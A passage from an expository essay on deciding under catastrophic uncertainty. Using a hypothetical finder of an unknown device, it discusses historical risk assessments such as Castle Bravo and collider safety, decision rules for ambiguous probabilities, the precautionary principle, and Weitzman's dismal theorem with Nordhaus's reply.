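Bethe thought the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, so it made no sense to talk about probabilities. He had been more cautious just after the war, when Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Ord and colleagues argue that a claim of impossibility only sets P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, to zero, and that the argument could still be wrong.

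### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb released 15. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, explains that the bomb contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and that the designers believed only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they had thought possible. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed a crew member.

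Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model. The designers understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was nearly twice the upper figure. Their range accounted only for uncertainty about the reactions they had included. The catch-all hypothesis from the previous section allows for the same kind of omission in a list of possible devices.

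The designers were leading experts who knew their work was dangerous, as were the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition. Nielsen is glad that the error was in the lithium calculation and not the nitrogen one. Two cases can't establish how often such calculations fail, but they do show that experts can make large errors even when the stakes are high. If the nitrogen calculation had underestimated the energy gain as badly as the designers underestimated the yield, a safety factor of 2 would not have been enough.

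### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that could turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

The physicists who reviewed the danger had theoretical reasons to think that such strangelets don't exist. They also argued from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If collisions like these could set off a runaway reaction, the Moon would probably be gone. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this argument in 1983 to address the fear that a collider could make empty space collapse into a different state.

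If natural cosmic-ray collisions with the Moon are similar enough to the artificial ones, the Moon's survival is evidence against every disaster the artificial ones could cause, including those nobody has imagined. The cosmic-ray argument therefore doesn't require a detailed theory of the danger, such as what a strangelet weighs or how it grows.

Deciding whether they are similar enough does take some theory. A cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and is less likely to react with the matter around it. Two beams that meet head-on can leave something almost at rest. The reviewers therefore had to make assumptions about how strangelets form and move, and their results varied with those assumptions. Kent reports these upper limits on the risk from ten years of running RHIC:

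| Review | Evidence | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues | Survival of the Moon | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion |
| Dar and colleagues, sudden destruction | Observed rate of exploding stars | 1 in 50 million |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | Observed rate of exploding stars | 1 in 500,000 |

These figures are upper bounds on the risk. A bound of one in 50 million means the evidence can't rule out a smaller risk, and the real risk may be zero. But Kent objects to using the bounds alone as reassurance. With about 6 billion people alive, a risk of one in 50 million amounts to 120 expected deaths, and one in 100,000 amounts to 60,000. He argues that matching existing policy on radiation hazards would require a risk of no more than about one in a million billion per year. After he criticised Busza and colleagues, they withdrew their claim that the weaker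 bounds left a comfortable margin, though they still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient.

Even this evidence from nature depends on a long argument. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis by Dar and colleagues. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the analysis was meant to bound.

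In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that Earth's survival shows such disasters are rare. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would find Earth intact even if the disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets form, and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

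For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the main worry was that it might create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments in sequence:

1. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would vanish almost immediately.
2. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would create charged black holes too, and matter would stop them inside the Earth, which has survived.
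3. If it were both stable and neutral, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have created similar black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers a way in which the one before it might fail, but they still thought the case incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for such a figure. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but a figure that small applies only if the physics is right.

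Even if the safety argument for colliders is flawed, the risk of a disaster seems quite low. Kent lists five things that would all have to be true for a strangelet to destroy the Earth, beginning with the existence of stable strange matter, and physicists have separate reasons to doubt the first three. A finder who doesn't know how a device works has no such list.

### When nature has already run the test

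The designers of Castle Bravo had only a calculation, which can miss anything left out of its model. The collider reviewers could also point to places where similar collisions had already happened naturally, and any reaction they had overlooked would have occurred there too.

The strength of this second kind of evidence depends on the number of trials and how closely they match the finder's own case. If the finder learned that 32 identical devices had been activated on distant planets without a catastrophe, it could reject a risk of 1 in 11 per activation with about 95% confidence, because the chance of 32 safe activations at that risk is below 5%. It wouldn't need to know how the devices worked. But it would have to have been able to observe the planets' destruction if that had happened, or the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found would apply again.

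There are no such trials for a device without precedent, and its age doesn't help much. If it has lain in the ground for a million years, through earthquakes and lightning strikes, that is good evidence that storing it is safe, but nothing in that time may have resembled switching it on.

Some of the device's effects may still have occurred in nature. If the finder could show that it releases less energy than an ordinary lightning strike, an explosion would not be a worry. But a device that copies itself, or a message with harmful instructions, could still cause a catastrophe, because neither needs much energy to start.

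For everything else, the finder has only models, and its best option is to get several arguments that don't share the same weaknesses. In the earlier case, one argument with a 30% chance of being flawed left a risk of 12%. If a second argument is equally reliable and fails independently of the first, there is only a 9% chance that both are flawed. If the risk is still 40% when both fail and zero otherwise, the total risk falls to 3.6%, and using the device becomes the better choice. A second team would reduce the risk much less if both teams assumed that the device's lithium-7 was inert, because the same mistake could undermine both arguments.

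## Choosing when the expected value has no clear sign

Even after several independent checks, the finder may be able to say only that p, the probability that the device is dangerous, lies between 2% and 20%, so using it could be worth anything from +78 to −120. The rules that decision theorists have proposed for this situation don't all lead to the same choice:

| Rule | What the finder compares (use, then withhold) | Choice |
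|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst outcomes: −1,000 and 0 | Withhold |
| Maxmin expected utility | Lowest expected values: −120 and 0 | Withhold |
| Hurwicz's rule with equal weights | Averages of the best and worst cases: −21 and 0 | Withhold |
| Minimax regret | Largest regrets: 120 and 78 | Withhold |
| E-admissibility | Whether each act is best for some p in the range | Either |
| Best estimate of 5% | Expected values: +45 and 0 | Use |
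| Best estimate of 11% | Expected values: −21 and 0 | Withhold |

### Rules for a range of probabilities

A finder who follows maximin picks the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The range of probabilities does not affect the choice, because the worst outcome of using the device is −1,000 whether p is 20% or one in a billion.

Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, does take account of the range. The finder works out each act's lowest expected value for any p in the range, then picks the act whose lowest value is highest. The lowest expected value of using the device is −120, so the finder withholds it. If new evidence narrowed the range to between 2% and 8%, that value would rise to +12 and the finder would use the device. Stewart (2025) explains in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the rule coincides with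 maximin when the evidence rules out no probabilities, and with ordinary expected value when it leaves only one.

Maxmin ignores how good things might be at the other end of the range. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed averaging the best and worst cases, with weights that reflect how cautious the agent is. If w is the weight on the worst case, the finder uses the device when

78 × (1 − w) − 120 × w > 0

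which is true when w is below 78/198, or about 0.39. Since the expected value falls in a straight line as p rises, choosing a weight has the same effect here as choosing a single p from the range. A weight of 0.39 corresponds to the break-even probability of 9.1%. But the weight comes from the finder's temperament and not from anything it knows about the device.

Under minimax regret, the finder chooses the act whose largest possible shortfall from the best act is smallest. Using the device falls short by 120 if p is really 20%, and withholding it falls short by 78 if p is really 2%, so the finder withholds it.

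Under this rule, adding an option the finder rejects can change the choice between the others. Suppose the device also has a high setting that triples both the gain and the loss, so that its expected value runs from +234 at 2% to −360 at 20%. At 2%, withholding now falls short of the best option by 234 and ordinary use by only 156. At 20%, ordinary use falls short by 120 and the high setting by 360. The largest regrets are 234 for withholding, 156 for ordinary use and 360 for the high setting, so the finder now uses the device on its ordinary setting. It's hard to see why a setting the finder rejects should make ordinary use more sensible. The reversal violates a basic consistency requirement, which Stewart calls property α, that an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed.

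Maxmin and minimax regret agree in the original case only because 20% is further from break-even than 2% is. If the range were 2% to 12%, using the device would be worth between −32 and +78. A finder who follows maxmin would still withhold it, but one who follows minimax regret would use it.

The philosopher Isaac Levi took a more permissive view, which allows any act that is E-admissible, meaning that it has the highest expected value for at least one of the probabilities the evidence supports. Using the device is best when p is below 9.1% and withholding it is best when p is above that, so the finder may do either. Levi and others added a second step, in which the agent applies maxmin to the admissible acts, and this would lead the finder to withhold the device. Stewart presents the two-step rule as a way to account for both trade-offs and caution. Because maxmin chooses only among admissible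 acts, caution can never lead the finder to an act that is worse than some alternative at every probability the evidence supports.

### Replacing the range with a best estimate

An orthodox Bayesian would settle on one figure for p and maximise expected value. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) defends this approach for US federal agencies that deal with extreme risks. He rejects John Maynard Keynes's view that some probabilities, such as those of a European war or of a given copper price twenty years ahead, cannot be quantified. Following Milton Friedman, Phillips-Robins argues that people act as if they had probabilities, whatever they say. For example, someone may claim that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but still go to work.

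A related argument is that if a person's betting odds violate the laws of probability, an opponent can combine bets so that the person loses whatever happens. One objection is that people can decline strange bets. Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice.

The finder has to decide whether to use the device, but this doesn't show that the finder needs a single probability. Someone who puts p above 9.1% would withhold the device, and so would someone who follows maxmin and has no best estimate of p.

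The political theorist Jon Elster thought one could get a political scientist to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on the estimate. Phillips-Robins responds that bad estimates are a reason to make better ones, and that cautious rules of thumb suffer from the same human biases. That is a good answer when better estimates are available, but the device's finder may have no evidence for choosing between 8% and 10%, and moving from one to the other reverses the decision.

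### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows why many people are dissatisfied with a single estimate. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people would rather draw from the first urn when the prize is for a red ball, and also when it is for a black ball. No single probability can explain both preferences, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn. Maxmin explains both, since the second urn might contain no balls of the winning colour.

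Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse finder who follows maxmin would value a device with a known 11% risk at −21, but one with a risk somewhere between 2% and 20% at −120, even though 11% is the midpoint of that range.

In the urn case, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on removes the ambiguity, because it gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the second urn contains. The finder can't do the same, because neither using the device nor withholding it would bring a gain if the device were dangerous. Tossing a coin to choose between them only halves the range, to between +39 and −60.

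A more serious charge is that ambiguity aversion leads people to make plans they won't carry out, as the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009. Another of Ellsberg's urns shows how. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone who follows maxmin has a ticket that pays $90 if the ball drawn is red or yellow. There may be no yellow balls, so the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3. A ticket that pays the same for black or yellow has a known 2/3 chance of winning, so they pay $1 to swap.

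Somebody then draws a ball and reveals only that it isn't yellow. If the person updates each probability in their set, the chance of red is now at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be zero, so they pay another $1 to exchange their ticket for one on red. Both earlier tickets would also have won on yellow, but yellow has been ruled out, so the new ticket pays exactly what the original would have, minus the fees.

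There are several replies:

- The person could look ahead, realise that they would switch back to red, and refuse the first swap. They lose no money, but they also give up a plan they thought was better, because they can't trust themselves to follow it.
- They could swap once and then stick to the plan. This means ignoring what maxmin would recommend after the news about the ball.
- The economist Brian Hill argued in 2020 that consistency should apply to the contingencies an agent actually planned for. Someone who never expected to hear about yellow balls hasn't abandoned a plan by reacting to the news.

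Of these, looking ahead seems the most useful to the finder, who can predict how it would react to various test results. The problem arises if the finder studies the device before making its final choice, but not if it will learn nothing more before then. In some cases, an ambiguity-averse agent would even turn down free information.

### Whether an unclear sign leaves any reason to act

Philosophers call a similar worry about the distant effects of ordinary actions "cluelessness". Stewart mentions the example of rescuing a drowning child from the Danube. The child might grow up to commit mass atrocities.

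Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that cases like this are usually harmless. The rescuer has no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future benefactor, so the possibilities cancel out. She was more concerned about what she called complex cluelessness, in which the agent has specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them. The device is a complex case because the finder has evidence that it is powerful, which makes both a great benefit and a catastrophe more likely, and nothing guarantees that these balance.

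Being clueless is different from being indifferent. If the finder were exactly indifferent between using and withholding the device, raising the benefit from +100 to +101 would make using it the better choice. With p anywhere between 2% and 20%, the same increase only moves the range of expected values to about +79 to −119, which still doesn't settle whether to use it.

In 2021, Andreas Mogensen explored what this might mean for charity. He considered a rule that permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. When there are only two acts, as with the device, this rule usually gives the same result as E-admissibility. Mogensen argued that if donors take long-run effects seriously, the rule may not require them to prefer an effective malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children. The same rule could permit the finder either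 to use the device or to withhold it. It seems wrong to leave a choice that might end civilization to the finder's preference.

Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022) examined robust satisficing, a rule from policy analysis under which people choose the option that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities. The choice depends on what counts as well enough. If the finder wants an expected value of at least −50, withholding achieves this for every p, and using the device does so only when p is at most 13.6%. If the finder wants at least +10, withholding never achieves this, and using the device does so when p is at most 8.2%.

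A newer proposal, bracketing, is to set aside the effects one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. This might help a donor who knows that a charity saves lives now but not what effects it will have in a thousand years. It doesn't help the finder of a device, because the danger the finder can't weigh is the main thing at stake. Setting that danger aside would leave only the benefits, so the finder would use every device it came across.

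The finder has reasons both to use the device and not to use it, but can't tell which are stronger. One way to decide is to add a cautious second step, as Levi did. That step needs an independent argument for caution, because the probabilities alone don't provide one.

### The precautionary principle

Supporters of the precautionary principle think they have such an argument. The principle has many versions. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, report the philosopher Neil Manson's view that each version specifies a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about what might cause it, and a remedy. In the 1998 Wingspread version, the damage is any harm to human health or the environment, the knowledge may fall short of full scientific proof, and the remedy is to take "precautionary measures".

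Turner and Hartzell object that this version of the precautionary principle is too vague to guide anyone. It doesn't specify who must take the measures, who pays, or how much precaution is enough. The finder might comply by withholding the device, adding safety controls to make harm less likely, activating it somewhere remote to limit the damage, or setting money aside for repairs, which would be useless after a catastrophe. The version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 requires even less. It only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures, so, as Turner and Hartzell point out, someone could comply by doing nothing and giving a different reason.

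Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, gives the principle a precise form by treating it as maximin. Since maximin leads to absurd results if people apply it everywhere, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that they should use it only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers have no information about probabilities, or have good reason to discount it sharply.
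2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The acts that maximin rules out have possible outcomes they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The finder's case meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, provided that withholding the device is safe. It also meets the realism condition, because even a 2% risk of catastrophe is too high to dismiss as fantasy.

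It's less clear that the finder should discount its probabilities. The range of 2% to 20% is rough, but it gives some information. If the finder trusts the range, maximin ignores information that maxmin expected utility would use. The case for maximin is stronger if the range is itself only a guess.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A device that might end disease or poverty offers gains that most people would care about a great deal, especially if life without it is bad. If the finder did care little about the benefit, it might not need a special rule. If the benefit were worth less than about 20 instead of 100, the break-even probability would fall below 2%, and withholding would have the higher expected value across the whole range. Gardiner's principle therefore helps mainly when the finder can't trust even its lowest estimate of the danger.

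*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule could capture what people mean by precaution. It compares precaution to navigation, where people take many different precautions at different stages between noticing a problem and resolving it. This fits much of what a sensible finder would do, such as approaching the device slowly and keeping a way to retreat. But the finder must eventually decide whether to activate the device, and these precautions may not settle that.

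Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, restricts precaution by the size of the harm. When catastrophic outcomes are possible, he thinks it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three grounds for this:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate how much expected value is at stake in a truly catastrophic loss.
- Politicians may delay unjustifiably when the costs of precautions are immediate and the benefits come much later.
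- Risk differs from uncertainty.

Of the three reasons, only the distinction between risk and uncertainty is a reason to depart from expected value. The other two are reasons to calculate it properly and then act on it. They give less support to a finder who has already put −1,000 in the table and doesn't face election. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein pairs this principle with one for irreversible harms, under which regulators who lack information should pay to keep open the option of preventing the harm later.

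### When precautions are dangerous too

Manson's best-known objection is to a version of the principle that requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Turner and Hartzell compare the objection to a standard reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. Destroying the device, for example, might leave no way to stop an asteroid.

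Requiring some evidence for a danger deals with the most far-fetched examples, but sometimes there is evidence on both sides, as in Baum's case of a machine that might kill everyone or save them from something else. Maxmin can handle such cases as long as the finder applies it to every option. If withholding the device carried up to a 30% chance of a catastrophe that a working device would prevent, the lowest expected value would be −300 for withholding it and −120 for using it, so the finder should use it. Hansson also concludes that precaution has to be symmetrical when applying maximin.

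Hansson also warns that the result depends on how people frame the decision, because caution in each separate choice can add up to incaution overall. Suppose a civilization has ten devices, any of which might stop an approaching asteroid, and a different committee reviews each one. Each committee notes that its own device could cause a catastrophe and that nine others are available, so it votes to withhold its device to avoid the worst case. With all ten devices withheld, the asteroid hits. The committees could have avoided this by treating the ten decisions as one, though it's often unclear where one decision ends and another begins. A finder who considers only their own device may not know whether others are relying on it.

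### How realistic a danger must be

Most defenders of the principle therefore ignore dangers below some threshold of plausibility. Above it, some require less evidence for precautions as the possible harm gets worse. Hansson thinks the line is difficult to draw in a principled way. Turner and Hartzell add that a demanding threshold defeats the principle's purpose, since the principle would no longer apply where the science is uncertain.

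That objection is weaker than it looks, because showing that a danger is real takes less evidence than measuring it. The finder can tell that p is well above one in a million without knowing whether it is 5% or 15%. Phillips-Robins objects that setting the threshold requires different numbers for different harms, so policymakers might as well use those numbers in a cost-benefit analysis. But such an analysis needs a single figure for p, and knowing that p is above a threshold doesn't provide one.

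Unreliable evidence causes a further difficulty, which the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson raised in 2015. Suppose a study estimates the risk at 10%, and the finder is only 50% confident in the study. Multiplying the two gives 5%. The less the finder trusts the study, the lower this figure gets, even though distrust seems like a reason for more caution.

One reply is that the multiplication is correct if the finder is considering a specific worst case, because weaker evidence for a particular disaster makes that disaster less credible. This holds only if the disaster can't happen when the study is unsound. The formula from Ord and colleagues has a second term for the risk when the study is unsound. If that risk is 20%, the total is 5% + 10% = 15%. Including the second term would change the finder's decision from using the device to not using it.

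### Whether precaution is consistent

Peterson argued in 2006 that precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other plausible principles of choice. Stewart extends two of his results.

Under one version of the precautionary principle, an agent must reject whichever of two acts is more likely to end in catastrophe, and may choose either if the chances are equal. Suppose devices A and B each have a 10% chance of catastrophe. With A, there is a 9% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that half of humanity dies. With B, these figures are reversed. This version lets the finder choose either device. But if the finder should make worse outcomes less likely, other things being equal, they have to choose B. Defenders of precaution can avoid this conflict by dropping the rule about equal chances, and Stewart accepts that they might want to.

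Peterson's other result is harder to avoid. It uses a weaker version that applies only when two acts have equally bad catastrophes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and one act is sufficiently more likely to cause its catastrophe. The agent must then reject that act. Peterson showed that this conflicts with the idea that people can trade some risk for some benefit. The following example has two more devices, with the same possible outcomes:

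| | Great benefit (+100) | No effect (0) | Catastrophe (−1,000) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device C | 10% | 88% | 2% | −10 |
| Device D | 90% | 7% | 3% | +60 |

If one extra percentage point is enough to count as "sufficiently more likely", the finder must choose C over D, even though D is nine times as likely to provide the benefit.

Critics thought Peterson had assumed too much. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected to the assumption that fatal and non-fatal outcomes are comparable in value. Daniel Steel doubted that anyone could say, non-arbitrarily, how much extra risk would exactly offset a given benefit. Stewart shows that the contradiction remains without either assumption. It arises if an agent finds the riskier act acceptable in even one case like this one, even if the agent can't rank all outcomes or compare all probabilities.

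In this general form, the result is close to a truism, since a ban on all such trades conflicts with accepting one. It is still useful because it shows how strict a defender of the principle has to be. A more moderate defender could redefine "sufficiently more likely". One option Stewart describes is to count D's catastrophe as sufficiently more likely only if it makes D's lowest expected value worse than C's. The finder may then choose D, but in such cases the principle is equivalent to maxmin expected utility.

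Paul Bartha and his co-authors prefer to keep a strict order of priority. In their approach, an agent first avoids catastrophe and only then considers expected value, which reverses the order of Levi's two steps. A finder who could safely withhold the device would therefore do so, however large the benefit of using it.

### Cost-benefit analysis with an argument in words

Phillips-Robins thinks governments should abandon the precautionary principle, partly because cost-benefit analysis is too entrenched in US regulation to replace. His other objections would also matter to someone who finds the device.

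He thinks the principle is too cautious. His example is a drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious safety problem that the trials missed. A regulator who looked only at the worst outcome would reject it. He also thinks the principle often gives no guidance. No policy eliminates the possibility of a terrible pandemic, so asking which one rules out the worst case doesn't help choose between policies, and research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or cause it.

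These are strong objections to maximin, but they mostly don't apply to maxmin expected utility. If the evidence showed that the device's risk was at most 0.001%, the lowest expected value of using it would be just under +100, and a finder who followed maxmin expected utility would use it. A government could also rank pandemic policies by their lowest expected values, even if none eliminated the danger.

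Phillips-Robins wants agencies to begin with a quantitative analysis that includes the uncertainty in its main figures. When the result depends on very small probabilities of enormous gains or losses, he thinks they should also make a convincing case in words.

In the argument in words, the finder would have to give reasons for thinking that p is above or below the break-even probability. Learning that the makers had kept the device in a sealed vault, far from where they lived, would be some reason to put p in the upper part of the range, while finding it in the ruins of an ordinary kitchen would be some reason to put p lower. Without such evidence, cost-benefit analysis can't settle the choice, and the finder needs one of the rules for ambiguity.

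## How much a catastrophic outcome should count

The rules for ambiguity were applied using an invented value of −1,000 for the catastrophe. Changing that value can settle the decision without any new evidence about the device. If the catastrophe is worth −100,000 and the benefit is still +100, the break-even probability falls from 9.1% to about 0.1% (100/100,100).

| Value of the catastrophe | Break-even probability | Expected value of using at p = 2% | At p = 20% |
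|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 20% | +90 | 0 |
| −1,000 | 9.1% | +78 | −120 |
| −4,900 | 2% | 0 | −900 |
| −100,000 | 0.1% | −1,902 | −19,920 |

If a finder puts p between 2% and 20%, the uncertainty about p affects the choice only if the catastrophe's value is between −400 and −4,900. Using the device is better across the whole range of p if the catastrophe is milder than −400, and withholding it is better across that range if the catastrophe is worse than −4,900.

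Two finders could easily differ by a factor of a hundred in how much they count a catastrophe, because one might count only people alive today and the other might also count everyone who would have lived later. Counting future people lowers the break-even probability only if it increases the loss by a larger factor than the gain. If the device's benefits would last as long as civilization does, counting future people might multiply both by a hundred, and the break-even probability would still be 9.1%.

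Suppose, then, that the finder knows p and only has to decide how heavily the worst outcome should weigh.

### Why repeated gambles can end in ruin

Suppose the finder can use the device repeatedly, with a 5% chance of catastrophe each time. Each use has an expected value of +45, so a finder who considers only the next use will always go ahead. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is below one half after 14 uses and about 0.6% after 100. If the finder never stops, the probability of catastrophe (what gamblers call ruin) approaches 1.

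Never stopping also has a positive expected value. On average there are 19 successes before the catastrophe, worth 1,900, so the total is +900. This assumes that the earlier benefits still count after civilization has ended. If the catastrophe wipes them out and leaves −1,000 overall, the finder has more to lose after each success. After nine successes it has 900, and the expected value of another use is 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 900, the same as stopping. So maximizing expected value leads to ruin here only if the finder leaves part of the loss out of the table.

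That correction doesn't help when the prizes grow with the stakes. Suppose an investor repeatedly bets all their money on a fair coin toss, tripling it if they win and losing it all if they lose. Each toss multiplies their expected wealth by 1.5. After 20 tosses, their expected wealth is over 3,000 times their starting wealth, but the chance that they have any money left is about one in a million. If utility is proportional to money, expected utility theory implies that they should keep betting.

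The usual reason for trusting averages is that good and bad luck even out. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) compares a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing with one that pays $4 either way. People might reasonably disagree about which to choose for a single toss. Over a long series, the first option is nearly certain to average close to $5 a toss, so almost everyone would choose it. But this works only if a player who loses one toss can play the next. Stewart associates worst-case rules with the maxim "Live to fight another day", and a catastrophe would leave no chance to do so.

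The result about ruin applies to policies of taking such risks repeatedly, and doesn't show that using the device once is a mistake. A finder who uses it once and then destroys it faces a 5% risk, whatever would have happened after 100 uses. But a civilization that finds ten such devices and accepts a 5% risk from each has about a 40% chance of catastrophe. Even over an endless series of uses, ruin isn't inevitable if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each use, the total never exceeds about 10%.

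### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Some catastrophes are worse than others, and the worst ones may dominate the calculation. Suppose a device has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and that each more serious kind of catastrophe is ten times as bad. The expected loss depends on how quickly the probabilities fall:

| Loss | Contribution if each kind is a twentieth as likely as the last | Contribution if each kind is a fifth as likely as the last |
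|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 80 |

However far the table continues, the contributions in the middle column add up to no more than 20, while the total for the right-hand column grows without limit. The chance of a benefit is worth almost 99, so a finder who counted only the first three rows of the right-hand column would use the device, but one who also counted the fourth would not.

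The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ordinary ignorance can produce this second pattern. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people can consume about two centuries from now, after climate damage. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Assume that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known spread. Extreme results are then very rare. Conte and Kelly (2021) give the chance of a result more than three standard deviations above the mean as 0.13%.
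2. In practice nobody knows the spread, and people have to estimate it from limited evidence. Averaging over the spreads it might have turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails.
3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the utility function Weitzman uses, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
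4. Far into the bad tail, this value rises faster than the probability falls, so adding up the products gives an infinite total.

The total is how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. If it were infinite, no sacrifice would be too great.

The two curves differ enormously in the tails. A result ten standard deviations below the mean has a chance of less than one in 10²³ under a normal distribution, but about one in 4,800 under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough, because disasters are too rare to provide much evidence of how likely they are.

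Weitzman knew that an infinite total would look like a mathematical trick, so he put a floor under consumption. He based it on what society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction, by analogy with what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. The floor is about 1% of present consumption with typical figures for an individual life, and about 0.1% if civilization is worth ten times as much per person. The floor makes the total finite, but the total still grows without limit as the value of civilization rises, so the answer depends on a value nobody knows. To show that this might matter in practice, he guessed from 22 studies that doubling greenhouse gases had about a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming, though he called such figures "wildly uncertain".

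### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), sets out the two main conditions. Losing the last bit of consumption must cause unlimited harm, and the distribution's tail must be fat enough.

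He argues against the first condition by imagining an asteroid that might hit the Earth, which people could deflect for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's utility function and no floor, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 10 to the power of minus one million. But real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus uses a model in which the chance of a collapse follows a power law. A lower exponent, k, means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as k + 1 is greater than α, a measure of risk aversion that Weitzman thinks might be about 2. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got about 4.2 for all the disasters and about 2.4 for the deepest, so even for the deepest, the expected value would be infinite only if α were at least about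 3.4.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus gives a fat tail to consumption itself, while Weitzman gives one to the logarithm of consumption, and Weitzman's assumption makes extreme collapses far more likely. The most extreme cases in the data come from Liberia, which could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them. Nobody has a record of global collapses, and the finder has none for its device.

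Nordhaus also points out that a terrible outcome matters to a decision only if the options differ in how likely they make it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to policy, however bad they were. The finder can likewise ignore any disaster that is equally likely whether or not it uses the device.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, a reply to the first of these papers, Weitzman (2009) said he cared more about the basic ideas than the mathematics he had used to express them. Economists have little evidence about the damage from extreme warming, so they extend formulas designed for mild warming. He pointed out that adding the harm from warming to the harm from lower consumption, instead of multiplying them, seems like a minor change but implied much stricter limits on emissions, even without uncertainty.

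Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for deciding when cost-benefit analysis applies. He is probably right that no real loss is infinite, but the finder has Weitzman's problem even with a finite loss, because its decision depends on whether it writes −1,000 or −100,000 in the table.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

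If a bad enough outcome can make up for a small probability, a sufficiently terrible one might seem to make up for any probability, however small. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows how hard this conclusion is to avoid. In its main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person will almost certainly die immediately, because the chance of getting any more life is less than one in 10²¹.

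There are three ways to respond:

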